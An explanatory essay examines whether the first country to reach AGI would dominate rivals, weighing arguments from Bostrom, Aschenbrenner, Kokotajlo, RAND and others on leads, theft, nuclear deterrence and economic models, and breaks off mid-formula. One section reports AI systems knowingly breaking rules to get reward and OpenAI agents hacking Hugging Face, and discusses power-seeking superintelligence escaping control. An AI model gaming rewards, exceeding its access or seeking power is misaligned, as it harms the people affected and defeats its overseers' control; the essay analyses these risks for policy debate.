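# Would the first country to build artificial general intelligence dominate the others, and is money spent on factories wasted if so?

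## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that could do nearly all the economically valuable mental work people do. Some people who expect it soon argue that the first country to build it will dominate the others, and that a government that devotes money, workers and political effort to reviving factories takes them away from the contest that matters. In a short June 2024 post on the blog EconLog, the economist Scott Sumner described the underlying conflict as one between two American nationalisms (Econlib 2024). One distrusts high tech and wants to bring back coal, steel and cars, with their blue-collar jobs. The other regards China as the main adversary, believes control of AI will decide military supremacy, and wants to bring in far more engineers from countries such as India and China.

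Sumner called them "nostalgic" and "future-oriented" nationalism, but wondered whether the future-oriented kind was nationalism at all. He suggested that perhaps only the nostalgic kind exists, and that it contains a contradiction, because its supporters want the 1950s back and also want to confront a rising China. He asked, "Can we do both?" but did not answer. In a postscript, he said neither version was his own view. He did not vouch for the claim about AGI either. He said he had no expertise and reported that "people much smarter than me" insist that military supremacy in this century will go to whichever country achieves AGI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a long essay arguing this earlier the same month.

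Sumner did not say that money for steel mills is wasted. That conclusion requires several steps beyond the AGI claim, and readers who commented under the post questioned different ones. Majid Hosseini did not expect to see AGI in his lifetime, because he regards large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, as a form of regression, or fitting curves to data. Sumner replied that nobody knows what human intelligence is and that it may be regression too. Kenneth Duda thought the date hopeless to predict. He wrote that experts in 2014 expected computers to need ten years to beat the best players of the board game Go, and that it took ten months. It actually took longer, as the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Duda still thought coal and steel a poor bet for military supremacy. A reader who signed as "steve" accepted that the winner in AI might gain economically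 but doubted that military victory would follow. He also expected a revived car industry to employ few people, since regaining the lead would take much higher productivity.

Readers also argued about immigrants. One objected that America had reached the Moon without Chinese or Indian engineers, and two others replied by citing the foreign-born scientists of the Manhattan Project and Wernher von Braun. The AI effort loses any engineer kept out by a visa rule, even if no factory is built, so part of the conflict between the two nationalisms is over people and politics and doesn't appear in any budget.

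The claim that Sumner passed on has a following in Washington, and some of the best descriptions of it come from its critics. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, written for the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn of an all-out race driven by the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes national security circles that picture a sprint to a finish line, to be decided in the next few years. According to an account quoted in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, key officials under President Biden believed AI was nearing a point that could give a country major military and economic advantages, and thought the risk of China getting there first was too great to ignore. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology firms have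 used the race with China to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation. The claim may still be true, but its popularity in Washington is weak evidence for it, because companies had their own reasons to spread it.

The Trump administration has answered yes to "Can we do both?" In March 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a conference of technology investors that he was a proud member of both tribes, the "techno-optimists" and the populists, and that they need not clash. According to NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism*, he argued that globalisation's demand for cheap labour had been bad for innovation. Even if that claim about incentives is true, a car plant and a data centre could still need the same electricians in the same year.

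### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in ways that change the argument. In 1997 Mark Gubrud used the term for systems that rival the human brain and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, as quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). OpenAI defines AGI in its mission statement as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but reporters found in late 2024 that its agreement with Microsoft tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Surveys of experts often define AGI as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, according to *Artificial General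 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

Under Gubrud's definition, a country could use AGI in any plant or army unit. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI more narrowly, as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He points out that this excludes physical work and most actual jobs. A country that reached AGI in Mollick's sense would still need workers, machines and buildings. The definition that best fits the argument lies between these two and covers AI that can do nearly all the economically valuable mental work people can do. Such a system might handle a company's taxes and then design a chip without its makers having to rebuild it. This definition leaves open who does the physical work.

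There is no agreed test for any of this, so anyone announcing a winner has some choice of which measure to use. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a test that compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, using psychologists' test batteries adapted for AI. It gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. In September 2026, a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took a different test, which involved exploring unfamiliar environments. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares its two scores on that test, 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps.

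Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). That month, an Anthropic mathematician also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The developers of the proof-checking language Lean have "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had already said in September that AGI was here, though AGI Society found that neither defined the term or gave a test for it. Mollick calls the newest Claude "almost" AGI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) that no car yet drives itself everywhere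 and no robot comes close to an eight-year-old.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A system that outdid the best physicists, generals and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a program that only excelled at chess would not. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence. Zweibelson (2026) uses the term this way in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for a Marine Corps press. He expects an AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, scale and scope within a decade, calls it AGI, and discusses what it will do to war. The difference matters because a system that merely equals a good engineer gives its owner many cheap engineers, which is a much smaller advantage than a mind no rival can outthink. Getting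 from AGI to superintelligence quickly would probably take an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and capability grows very fast.

A first-mover advantage is a temporary lead that comes from being first. If one country's firms had AGI a year before anyone else, they could sell software and drug designs that nobody could match until the others caught up. A decisive strategic advantage is much larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the lead required depends on the period, so one that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today. A few regiments with machine guns and a secure supply of ammunition might have been enough in 1000. Domination may also require more than the power to destroy,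 since Russia could destroy American cities but could not govern them.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes an intermediate state of competition, in which an early lead compounds until the follower cannot restore the balance. For instance, higher income might pay for more computing power, which would raise income further. According to a summary of that work with the same title, its model tracks gaps in income and leaves out military and geopolitical power. A country could therefore gain this advantage without dominating any other.

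The opportunity cost of using a resource in one way is the value of its best alternative use. Wiring a car plant takes an electrician away from the AI effort if she would otherwise have wired a data centre, but not if she would otherwise have been out of work.

### Which factories

Manufacturing investment covers public and private spending on factories and equipment, including support from subsidies and tariffs. In the argument, all of this counts as a single category, though it includes very different things.

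Sumner's nostalgic nationalists want steel mills and car plants, chiefly for the jobs and for the towns around them. The argument applies most strongly to these plants, because nobody builds them to speed up AI research. Arms plants that make shells, ships or drones are harder to judge. If AGI settles the balance of power in a few years, their output protects a country only until then. But those years could be dangerous, especially if a rival that is losing the race decides to stop the race by force.

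Chip factories make the processors that developers use to train and run AI models, so anyone who believes that the first country to build AGI wins everything ought to want more of them. Much the same is true of factories that make power equipment, batteries and robots. Data centres need transformers and a steady supply of electricity, and robots would let an AI act on the physical world.

A country may not be able to keep only the industries it considers strategic. In *Manufacturing Matters*, Patrick Collison records the view that manufacturing depends on network effects and economies of scale, so a country that hopes to "win in drones but not in dishwashers" is fooling itself. On this view, the dishwasher plant keeps in business the motor suppliers and toolmakers that the drone plant will need. He also records the opposite view, that the departure of much American manufacturing was fine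 and countries should specialise in what they do best. If the first view is right, even a plant that a politician wants purely for jobs may have some strategic value, though how much depends on supply chains.

### Five premises

The conclusion that money for factories is wasted, because the first country to AGI will dominate, rests on five premises:

1. AGI will come soon enough to matter for today's budgets.
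2. One country will have a clear lead.
3. The lead will become lasting dominance.
4. Factories and AI draw on the same scarce resources.
5. Factories add little to reaching AGI or to using it.

How soon AGI would have to arrive for the money spent on a factory to be wasted depends on the factory. A new car factory may run for decades. Its owners would still be paying for the building if AGI came in 2030, but by 2060 the factory would have earned back its cost and worn out. Brockman's date for AGI has already passed, and Hosseini's is beyond his own lifetime.

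A country has a clear lead only if its rivals are well behind when the lead matters and cannot quickly copy or steal what it has. There must also be a definite milestone that one country can reach first. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework as treating intelligence as continuous and many-sided. If intelligence is measured that way, two countries can each be ahead in different respects, and there may never be a particular day when one of them "gets" AGI.

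Even a country with an undisputed lead would dominate the others only if it could turn that lead into power over them and make it last. The RAND paper on the right race predicts a long race in which the advantage goes to the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy. AI would have to spread to factories as well as other workplaces.

The premise about scarce resources assumes something like a single national budget, in which each dollar spent on steel leaves a dollar less for AI. Econlib's *contradictions in our national resources* denies that such a budget exists, because in a market economy "our national resources" belong to individuals. An investor who loses a steel subsidy may buy property in Florida rather than invest in data centres. The objection is sound for money but weaker for physical bottlenecks, since steel and AI companies can still bid against each other for the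 same transformers or electricians and drive up the price for both.

Whether factories add little depends on the kind of factory. The premise is plausible for a steel mill that a government keeps open for the sake of a town, but it is clearly false for a chip factory.

This particular case against factories needs all five premises to be true. A reader can therefore believe that AGI is near, that the United States will get there first and that it will dominate afterwards, and still want the factories, either because they use nothing that AI is short of or because AI needs them. If anything, those three beliefs give a reader a stronger reason to pay for chip and transformer plants. Even if the argument fails, some plants may still be bad investments. The reader called steve, for example, doubted for reasons unrelated to AGI that new car plants would bring the old jobs back.

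The argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each of them an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole argument about a one in three chance. A supporter of the argument can reply that a one in three chance of a rival dominating the world is still reason enough to move money out of steel. The reply has force where the doubt is about timing, the lead or what the lead brings, because a small probability of an enormous loss can outweigh a likely small gain. It does not help with the last two premises, because if a factory takes nothing from the AI effort, or supplies it, closing the factory does not improve the odds in the race, however high the stakes are.

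## Reasoned arguments that a first developer would dominate, and the objections

Most writers who expect the first developer of powerful AI to dominate build on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom reasoned that an intelligence explosion could begin once AI can do the work of AI researchers. If the explosion takes only days or weeks, the first project to start it will probably finish before its nearest rival begins, and will own the world's only superintelligence. It could then stop anyone else from building another. Bostrom called the result a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. If the explosion took decades, he thought, several projects could advance side by side.

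Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, find the same argument in several later texts and call it the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, AI automates AI research, so a small lead grows until no rival can close it. The leader then uses its AI for weapons and industry, and can eventually disarm its opponents cheaply. They quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". But in late 2026, at least three companies are still releasing flagship models within days of one another.

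The chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) gives the most detailed account of how this would work between states. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. As they solve robotics, robot factories multiply and the leader's economy grows by tens of percent a year. The leader can then build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Aschenbrenner says that a lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. If AI improved fast enough, he thinks a few months might be enough.

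In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agree with Aschenbrenner about what a nation with sole possession of superintelligence could do, and compare it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they expect rivals who share this view to sabotage any project that comes close, so they doubt that any nation would gain sole possession. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

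### Whether a short lead would grow

Bostrom's reasoning works best if AI improves suddenly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to show that one project could also get far enough ahead to dominate when many projects improve gradually. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo then claimed that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it stood 30 years earlier. At 10 to 100 times the pace, a lead of about four months to three years would be worth as much as those 30 years.

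He argued that a single AI project could build up such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while reading everyone else's. He saw no reason why spies would work ten times faster just because research did, or why investors would become ten times less patient. On these assumptions, he put the chance that some project would be able to take over the world at 30% or more. He mistakenly equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of progress at the industrial-era pace, but the speeds he assumed give 5 to 50 years.

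For example, suppose two countries have equal military technology, and one acquires an AI that speeds up its military research tenfold six months before the other acquires the same AI. In those six months, the leader completes research that would have taken five years at the old pace, while its rival completes half a year's worth, so the leader ends up four and a half years ahead. The gap stops growing once the rival speeds up too, but it may never close.

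That is well short of the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner puts at 20 to 30 years. With a tenfold speed-up, a country would need a head start of two to three and a half years to get that far ahead, which is at the upper end of his "year or two or three". To do it in six months, AI would have to speed up research about 40 to 60 times. His claim that months could be enough therefore depends on a much faster intelligence explosion than the one he describes, in which a century of progress takes a decade.

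The example also assumes that the leader is still six months ahead when research speeds up. Kokotajlo later decided that this was a mistake. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he says he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 ideas a year, the project is a year ahead. If everyone starts to find ideas ten times faster, the rival needs only about five weeks to find the same 100. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that the rival lacks.

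Whether the first developer could dominate depends on where its ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas to themselves to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays the same. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from published work, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in time shrinks greatly.

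In the worked example, if all the research is secret, the six-month lead lasts and is worth about five years of progress at the old pace. If the leader's secret knowledge doesn't grow, the lead is worth only six months at the old pace, and a rival working ten times faster makes it up in about 18 days. Kokotajlo concluded, "My original argument was wrong." He still believed that a short lead would be decisive if it lasted, and he thought a single company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. His argument was the one that didn't need a sudden leap, so without it the case for dominance depends more heavily on either a very fast intelligence explosion or very good secrecy.

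President Trump insists that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). However, in *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* (2025), Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, writes that AI will progress continuously and that there is no single finish line. If a company or nation declares that it has AGI, he expects this to be more of a marketing milestone than a technical one. Whereas a slight difference in speed separates gold from silver in the Olympic 100 metres, Ng says that greater prowess in AI brings a proportionate advantage in economic growth and national power.

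*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a similar point, that dominance might depend on the size of a country's lead. A country with AI at capability level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of a race seem to imagine instead that some level of AI beats every level below it.

Ng's claim is more convincing for income than for war. A 5% lead in income makes a country only 5% richer, but a modest military edge can decide who wins a war. Kokotajlo illustrates this with chess Elo ratings, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. By the same formula, a 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning. If wars were like chess, the moderately stronger side would usually win everything at stake. In a war between nuclear powers, though, the loser can destroy the winner's cities. If Ng is right about national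 power generally, a government can weigh a dollar for AI against a dollar for steel in the ordinary way, because it would lose something, but not everything, by coming second in AI.

### Theft and sabotage

A leader could also lose its secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels for AI developers, of which only the highest would keep out the best-resourced state attackers. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and that no fix would get them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, gets the finished model without paying to train it. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation and may require only a customer account.

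Aschenbrenner agrees with most of this. He calls it "trivial" for China to infiltrate American labs, and expects China to steal the key algorithms unless the labs tighten their security very soon. If China stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and might even overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions. He wants the labs locked down to prevent this. So even in the best-known case for American dominance, the lead depends on better security than the labs had when he wrote.

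Theft might not erase the whole lead. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. A thief needs skilled people and enough computers to run and improve the stolen AI, and a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies. The leader could also use its own AI to find holes in its defences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

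A rival that can't steal the leader's advances may attack its project instead. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and keep missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the promise of dominance creates this danger, because a state that expects a rival's project to leave it defenceless has good reason to attack first. A country could avoid the danger if its rivals did not understand what was at stake or if it kept the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. Rivals might also hold back because they thought they could win the race themselves, but then the race would be close, and the leader could not count on winning.

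Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so they are partly re-examining their own argument. The three expect politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, and they find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

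Sabotage would probably not end a rival's programme. Researchers can keep improving algorithms without a giant data centre, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that matching today's most advanced AI will eventually not require one. But a cyberattack that delayed the leader by six months would still erase a six-month lead.

### From designs to weapons

Even if the leader keeps its secrets and its data centres, and has five years' worth of new military research, it does not yet have five years' worth of new weapons. Engineers have to test the designs, factories have to retool, and soldiers have to learn to use the new weapons. Suppose a missile normally takes ten years, with four for research and design and six for trials, production and training. If AI speeds up only the research and design tenfold, those four years shrink to about five months, but the whole programme still takes 6.4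 years, an overall speed-up of about 1.6 times. A rival six months behind in AI would have its own version six months later, so the leader would be the only one with the missile for half a year, and would have only half a year's output of it.

Rendall and colleagues note that sceptics make this objection about the economy too, since even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. *Against racing to AGI* cites the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that countries will quickly turn AI into military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that, on this view, military strength depends mainly on how many of the most important weapons, such as drones, a country has, and that robotics has progressed comparatively slowly.

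One of Aschenbrenner's two replies is that robots will speed up production as well as research. If so, the six years in the example would shrink too, and a lead in AI would bring a lead in numbers. But dominance would then depend on factories, and on whoever can supply them with machines, materials and electricity. Aschenbrenner also says that the main constraint on the largest AI training clusters will be "industrial mobilization", not chips, and that China builds better than the United States does. His case for putting AGI first is among the strongest, and it makes industry essential both before and after AGI arrives. It therefore offers little support for giving up factories in general, although it does not justify every factory.

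His other reply is that some weapons need no factories. He suggests that a superintelligence might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking alone, before anyone had deployed it widely. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that AGI could outperform humans most clearly in cyberwar. But he points out that it would have no reliable way into systems physically cut off from outside networks, and that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use all it had. Those attacks were the work of human hackers, so they are a weaker guide to what a superhuman one could do, though it would still face the physical separation.

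Katzke and Futerman make their argument about superintelligence because it is the clearest case for a decisive military advantage. But with AGI, they write, a state might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy rather than by leading its development. RAND's paper on the right race predicts the same.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can do without miracle weapons. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three or five times as many troops against such defences, but the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers. It still won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He credits guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and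 better sensors and tank sights.

The figures show that a lead in fairly ordinary technology can turn a battle into a rout. But the coalition had other advantages. It spent five months assembling its forces in safety and bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the 100-hour ground war began. Iraq could not strike the American mainland and had no ally willing to fight for it. Saddam Hussein also stayed in power for another twelve years, because the coalition drove his army out of Kuwait and stopped. Even this victory fell far short of world domination as Bostrom defines it.

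Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes from the later Iraq War that militaries unprepared for modern battle should not fight a conventional war against an elite opponent. He expects AGI to widen the gap between such militaries and elite ones, but to bring smaller gains against an advanced military that lacks only AGI. One reason is that capable opponents make themselves unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, no player, however intelligent, can expect to win more than a third of the rounds against an opponent who chooses at random. War offers better opportunities than that, but they usually come with risk. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 relied on deceiving the Allies about the main direction of attack, and the Allies could have encircled the attacking army if they had recognized the deception sooner. Weisiger argues that an AGI might have found the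 same plan, but that it would still have been a gamble.

He also expects opponents to adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple netting. Troops who disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time are very hard to break through, and "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". Each side concentrates its fire on whatever is hurting it most, so a military that used AGI well would keep losing equipment. How fast its factories could replace that equipment would limit what the military could achieve.

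A supporter of the dominance argument could answer that this evidence comes from wars between humans who innovate at about the same speed. If one side invents things ten times faster, the other may work out how to stop a drone only after the leader has replaced it. A superintelligence might also invent a weapon that its opponent has never considered. Weisiger's objections are therefore strongest against a lead of a few years, and weaker against the lead of several decades that a very steep intelligence explosion would produce. Aschenbrenner's claim about months depends on an explosion that steep.

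### Nuclear retaliation

Unlike Iraq in 1991, China has nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI can give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it stops a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate. They write that the United States might ultimately win an all-out war with China today, but is not willing to risk losing a major city to do so. A conventional army that could win in 100 hours would not remove that risk.

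Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would probably overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. He argues that better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. As evidence of what superior defences can do, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel with what he describes as 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies intercepted "99%". More than half of them were drones, and if all 300 had been nuclear missiles, a 99% interception rate would have let three through.

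The leader could combine these methods, which strengthens the case. Suppose that a rival has 100 hidden launchers with one warhead each, and that the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher before it fires. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37%. But if missile defences also stop 99% of the warheads fired by the remaining launchers, the chance that any warhead lands falls to about 1%.

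A president would have to decide whether to believe that 1%. The leader can't test either figure against the rival's real arsenal without starting the war. The attempts would probably not be independent, since a flaw that hid one submarine from the sensors could hide them all. The rival would also respond, perhaps by adding launchers and decoys or by deciding to fire as soon as it detected an attack.

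Many specialists think these difficulties are decisive. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, though he worries that it could put weapons of mass destruction into more hands. According to Rendall and colleagues, he believes that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. Weisiger argues that as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop, rational leaders will almost never attempt a disarming strike.

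Others take the danger more seriously. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) notes that military planners have long considered attacks to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* acknowledges that superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" that disables enemy command systems. Rendall and colleagues suspect that people may be unable to judge the question, much as gorillas could not have worked out how humans would defeat them. This is a good reason not to call a disarming strike impossible, but it doesn't support Aschenbrenner's view that one is likely to work, because if nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do, its owner can't be confident of success either.

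The legal think tank LawAI concludes that nuclear deterrence matters more to the outcome than AGI does. The winner of the race will not "rule the world" as long as deterrence holds, and if AGI undermines it, the world is in grave danger whoever wins. Rendall and colleagues add that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A country could therefore suffer the worst consequences of the race even if no country could dominate.

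### What the winner could do with its power

Military superiority also doesn't guarantee control. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to get the governments it wanted. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have only stone-age technology and have often met outsiders with violence. The island is a weak example, as he partly concedes, because modern states have so little to gain there. Weisiger thinks AGI could make occupation harder, since people who suspected that every friendly message was machine-made propaganda might resist more fiercely.

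These failures matter most for a leader that wants to govern other countries. A leader that only wants to prevent anyone else from building superintelligence might be able to do so by repeatedly destroying data centres, or threatening to. Aschenbrenner hopes that even this will be unnecessary. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that once it is clear the United States will win, it should offer China a deal. China would get a share of the technology's peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference, and would accept limits on the technology's spread. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would wait for the United States to finish without attacking, and would then either give in or be defeated with acceptable losses.

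### A company, a country or the AI itself

In the arguments so far, the winner has been a country, but private companies build today's leading models. In his review, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano found it plausible for a major power to pull ahead and win a war, but not for something as small as a company. Kokotajlo thought they had been discussing different scenarios. He had in mind a company that took over the American government from within, through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than one that fought it.

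Katzke and Futerman see a similar danger in a state-run project. An AI that could overpower foreign armies would give the few people controlling it unprecedented power at home, and they doubt that democratic checks and balances would survive. In either case, the winning country's citizens might not hold the power. A less dramatic problem is that a company has foreign customers. If it sells its best model abroad, other countries share in the benefits and can try to distil the model. If the government forbids the sales or nationalises the company, rivals have a clearer sign that the government is seeking dominance, and more reason to attack.

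The winning system might also be beyond anyone's control. Rendall and colleagues argue that in a race, a rival may get ahead, the race may cause a war, and humans may lose control of the AI they build. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so an AI may act very differently once it is in use. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, so a superintelligence might seek both without any ill will towards people. Rendall and colleagues point out that current systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward, and cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents were nowhere near superintelligent, so the incident is limited evidence about a superintelligence, but it does show that a leading developer can lose control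 of its current systems.

This objection is a particular problem for the dominance argument because both start from the same assumptions. Katzke and Futerman observe that an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's armies would also be strong enough to threaten the state that built it. They add that such an AI would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which in theory is when the risk of losing control is greatest. Slower growth would be safer, but it would also make it easier for rivals to keep up.

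Aschenbrenner takes this risk seriously and uses it as another reason to get far ahead. He argues that the United States could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its AI was safe if it had a lead of two years, but not if it had a lead of two months. This reply is sound if the lead is long. But a country that is six months ahead and stops for six months loses its whole lead, and if AI has sped up research tenfold, it gives up about five years of progress at the old pace.

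## Economic models, games and scenarios

A lead in AI grows if it compounds faster than rivals catch up, and shrinks otherwise. In RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the economist Tobias Sytsma modeled both forces together to find out when a temporary lead would become lasting. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would be enough to make it last, but that a lead could also grow without one. However, he had assumed that AI progress feeds on itself in nearly all the simulations that ended with an enormous gap.

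His model has a leader and a follower, which can be single countries or groups of allies. Each produces one all-purpose good with capital, human labour and AI labour. The leader can be ahead in technology (how good its AI is), in deployment (how widely its economy uses AI) and in hardware (the chips, data centres and electricity it has for running AI). Its lead in income is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

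Here Δ is the gap between leader and follower, y is income per person, κ is capital per person, x is technology and z is deployment. The weight α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. He measures every gap in natural logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, and a gap of 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

Suppose that the gaps in technology and deployment add up to 1. Before investment responds, the income gap is 0.7, which makes the leader twice as rich. Higher productivity then attracts investment until the capital gap is also 1, and the leader ends up 2.7 times as rich. Sytsma ran the model with investment adjusting either at once or slowly. If hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of an income gap but cannot prevent it.

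### Two ways for a lead to grow

At the start of each run, the leader gets a boost in technology, deployment and hardware that lasts between three months and two years. The outcome after the boost fades depends mainly on six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast a technology gap closes (if negative) or widens (if positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
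| λz | How fast a deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much a lead in income adds to the lead in hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |

A λx of −0.14, for example, means that a technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it, because the follower copies the leader and does research of its own. The model represents an intelligence explosion with a positive λx, which means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up.

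Without an intelligence explosion, a lead can still grow through what Sytsma calls a deployment flywheel. A country that uses AI more widely learns more about how to improve it, and better AI is worth using in more places. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when

βρ > λxλz

In Sytsma's model, the lead grows if βρ, the strength of the loop between use and improvement, is greater than λxλz, the strength of the forces that close the gaps in technology and deployment. In his flywheel example, β and ρ are both 0.9, and λx and λz are both −0.2. The lead grows because βρ is 0.81 and λxλz is only 0.04. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 (about 10%) in both technology and deployment, catch-up takes 0.02 a year off each gap, but the loop adds 0.09. In his "scaling wall" example, AI progress stalls and the loop is weak. Here β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and λx and λz are both −0.25. The lead disappears because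 βρ is 0.005, which is less than the 0.0625 for λxλz.

A country short of chips or electricity can't use AI as widely as it would like. The model represents this with a bottleneck that holds deployment back when it runs ahead of hardware. The lead can then grow through a hardware-reinvestment loop, in which higher income pays for more hardware, more hardware allows wider use, and wider use improves the technology and raises income again. With investment that adjusts at once, the condition is

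βμ > λx(λh + μ)

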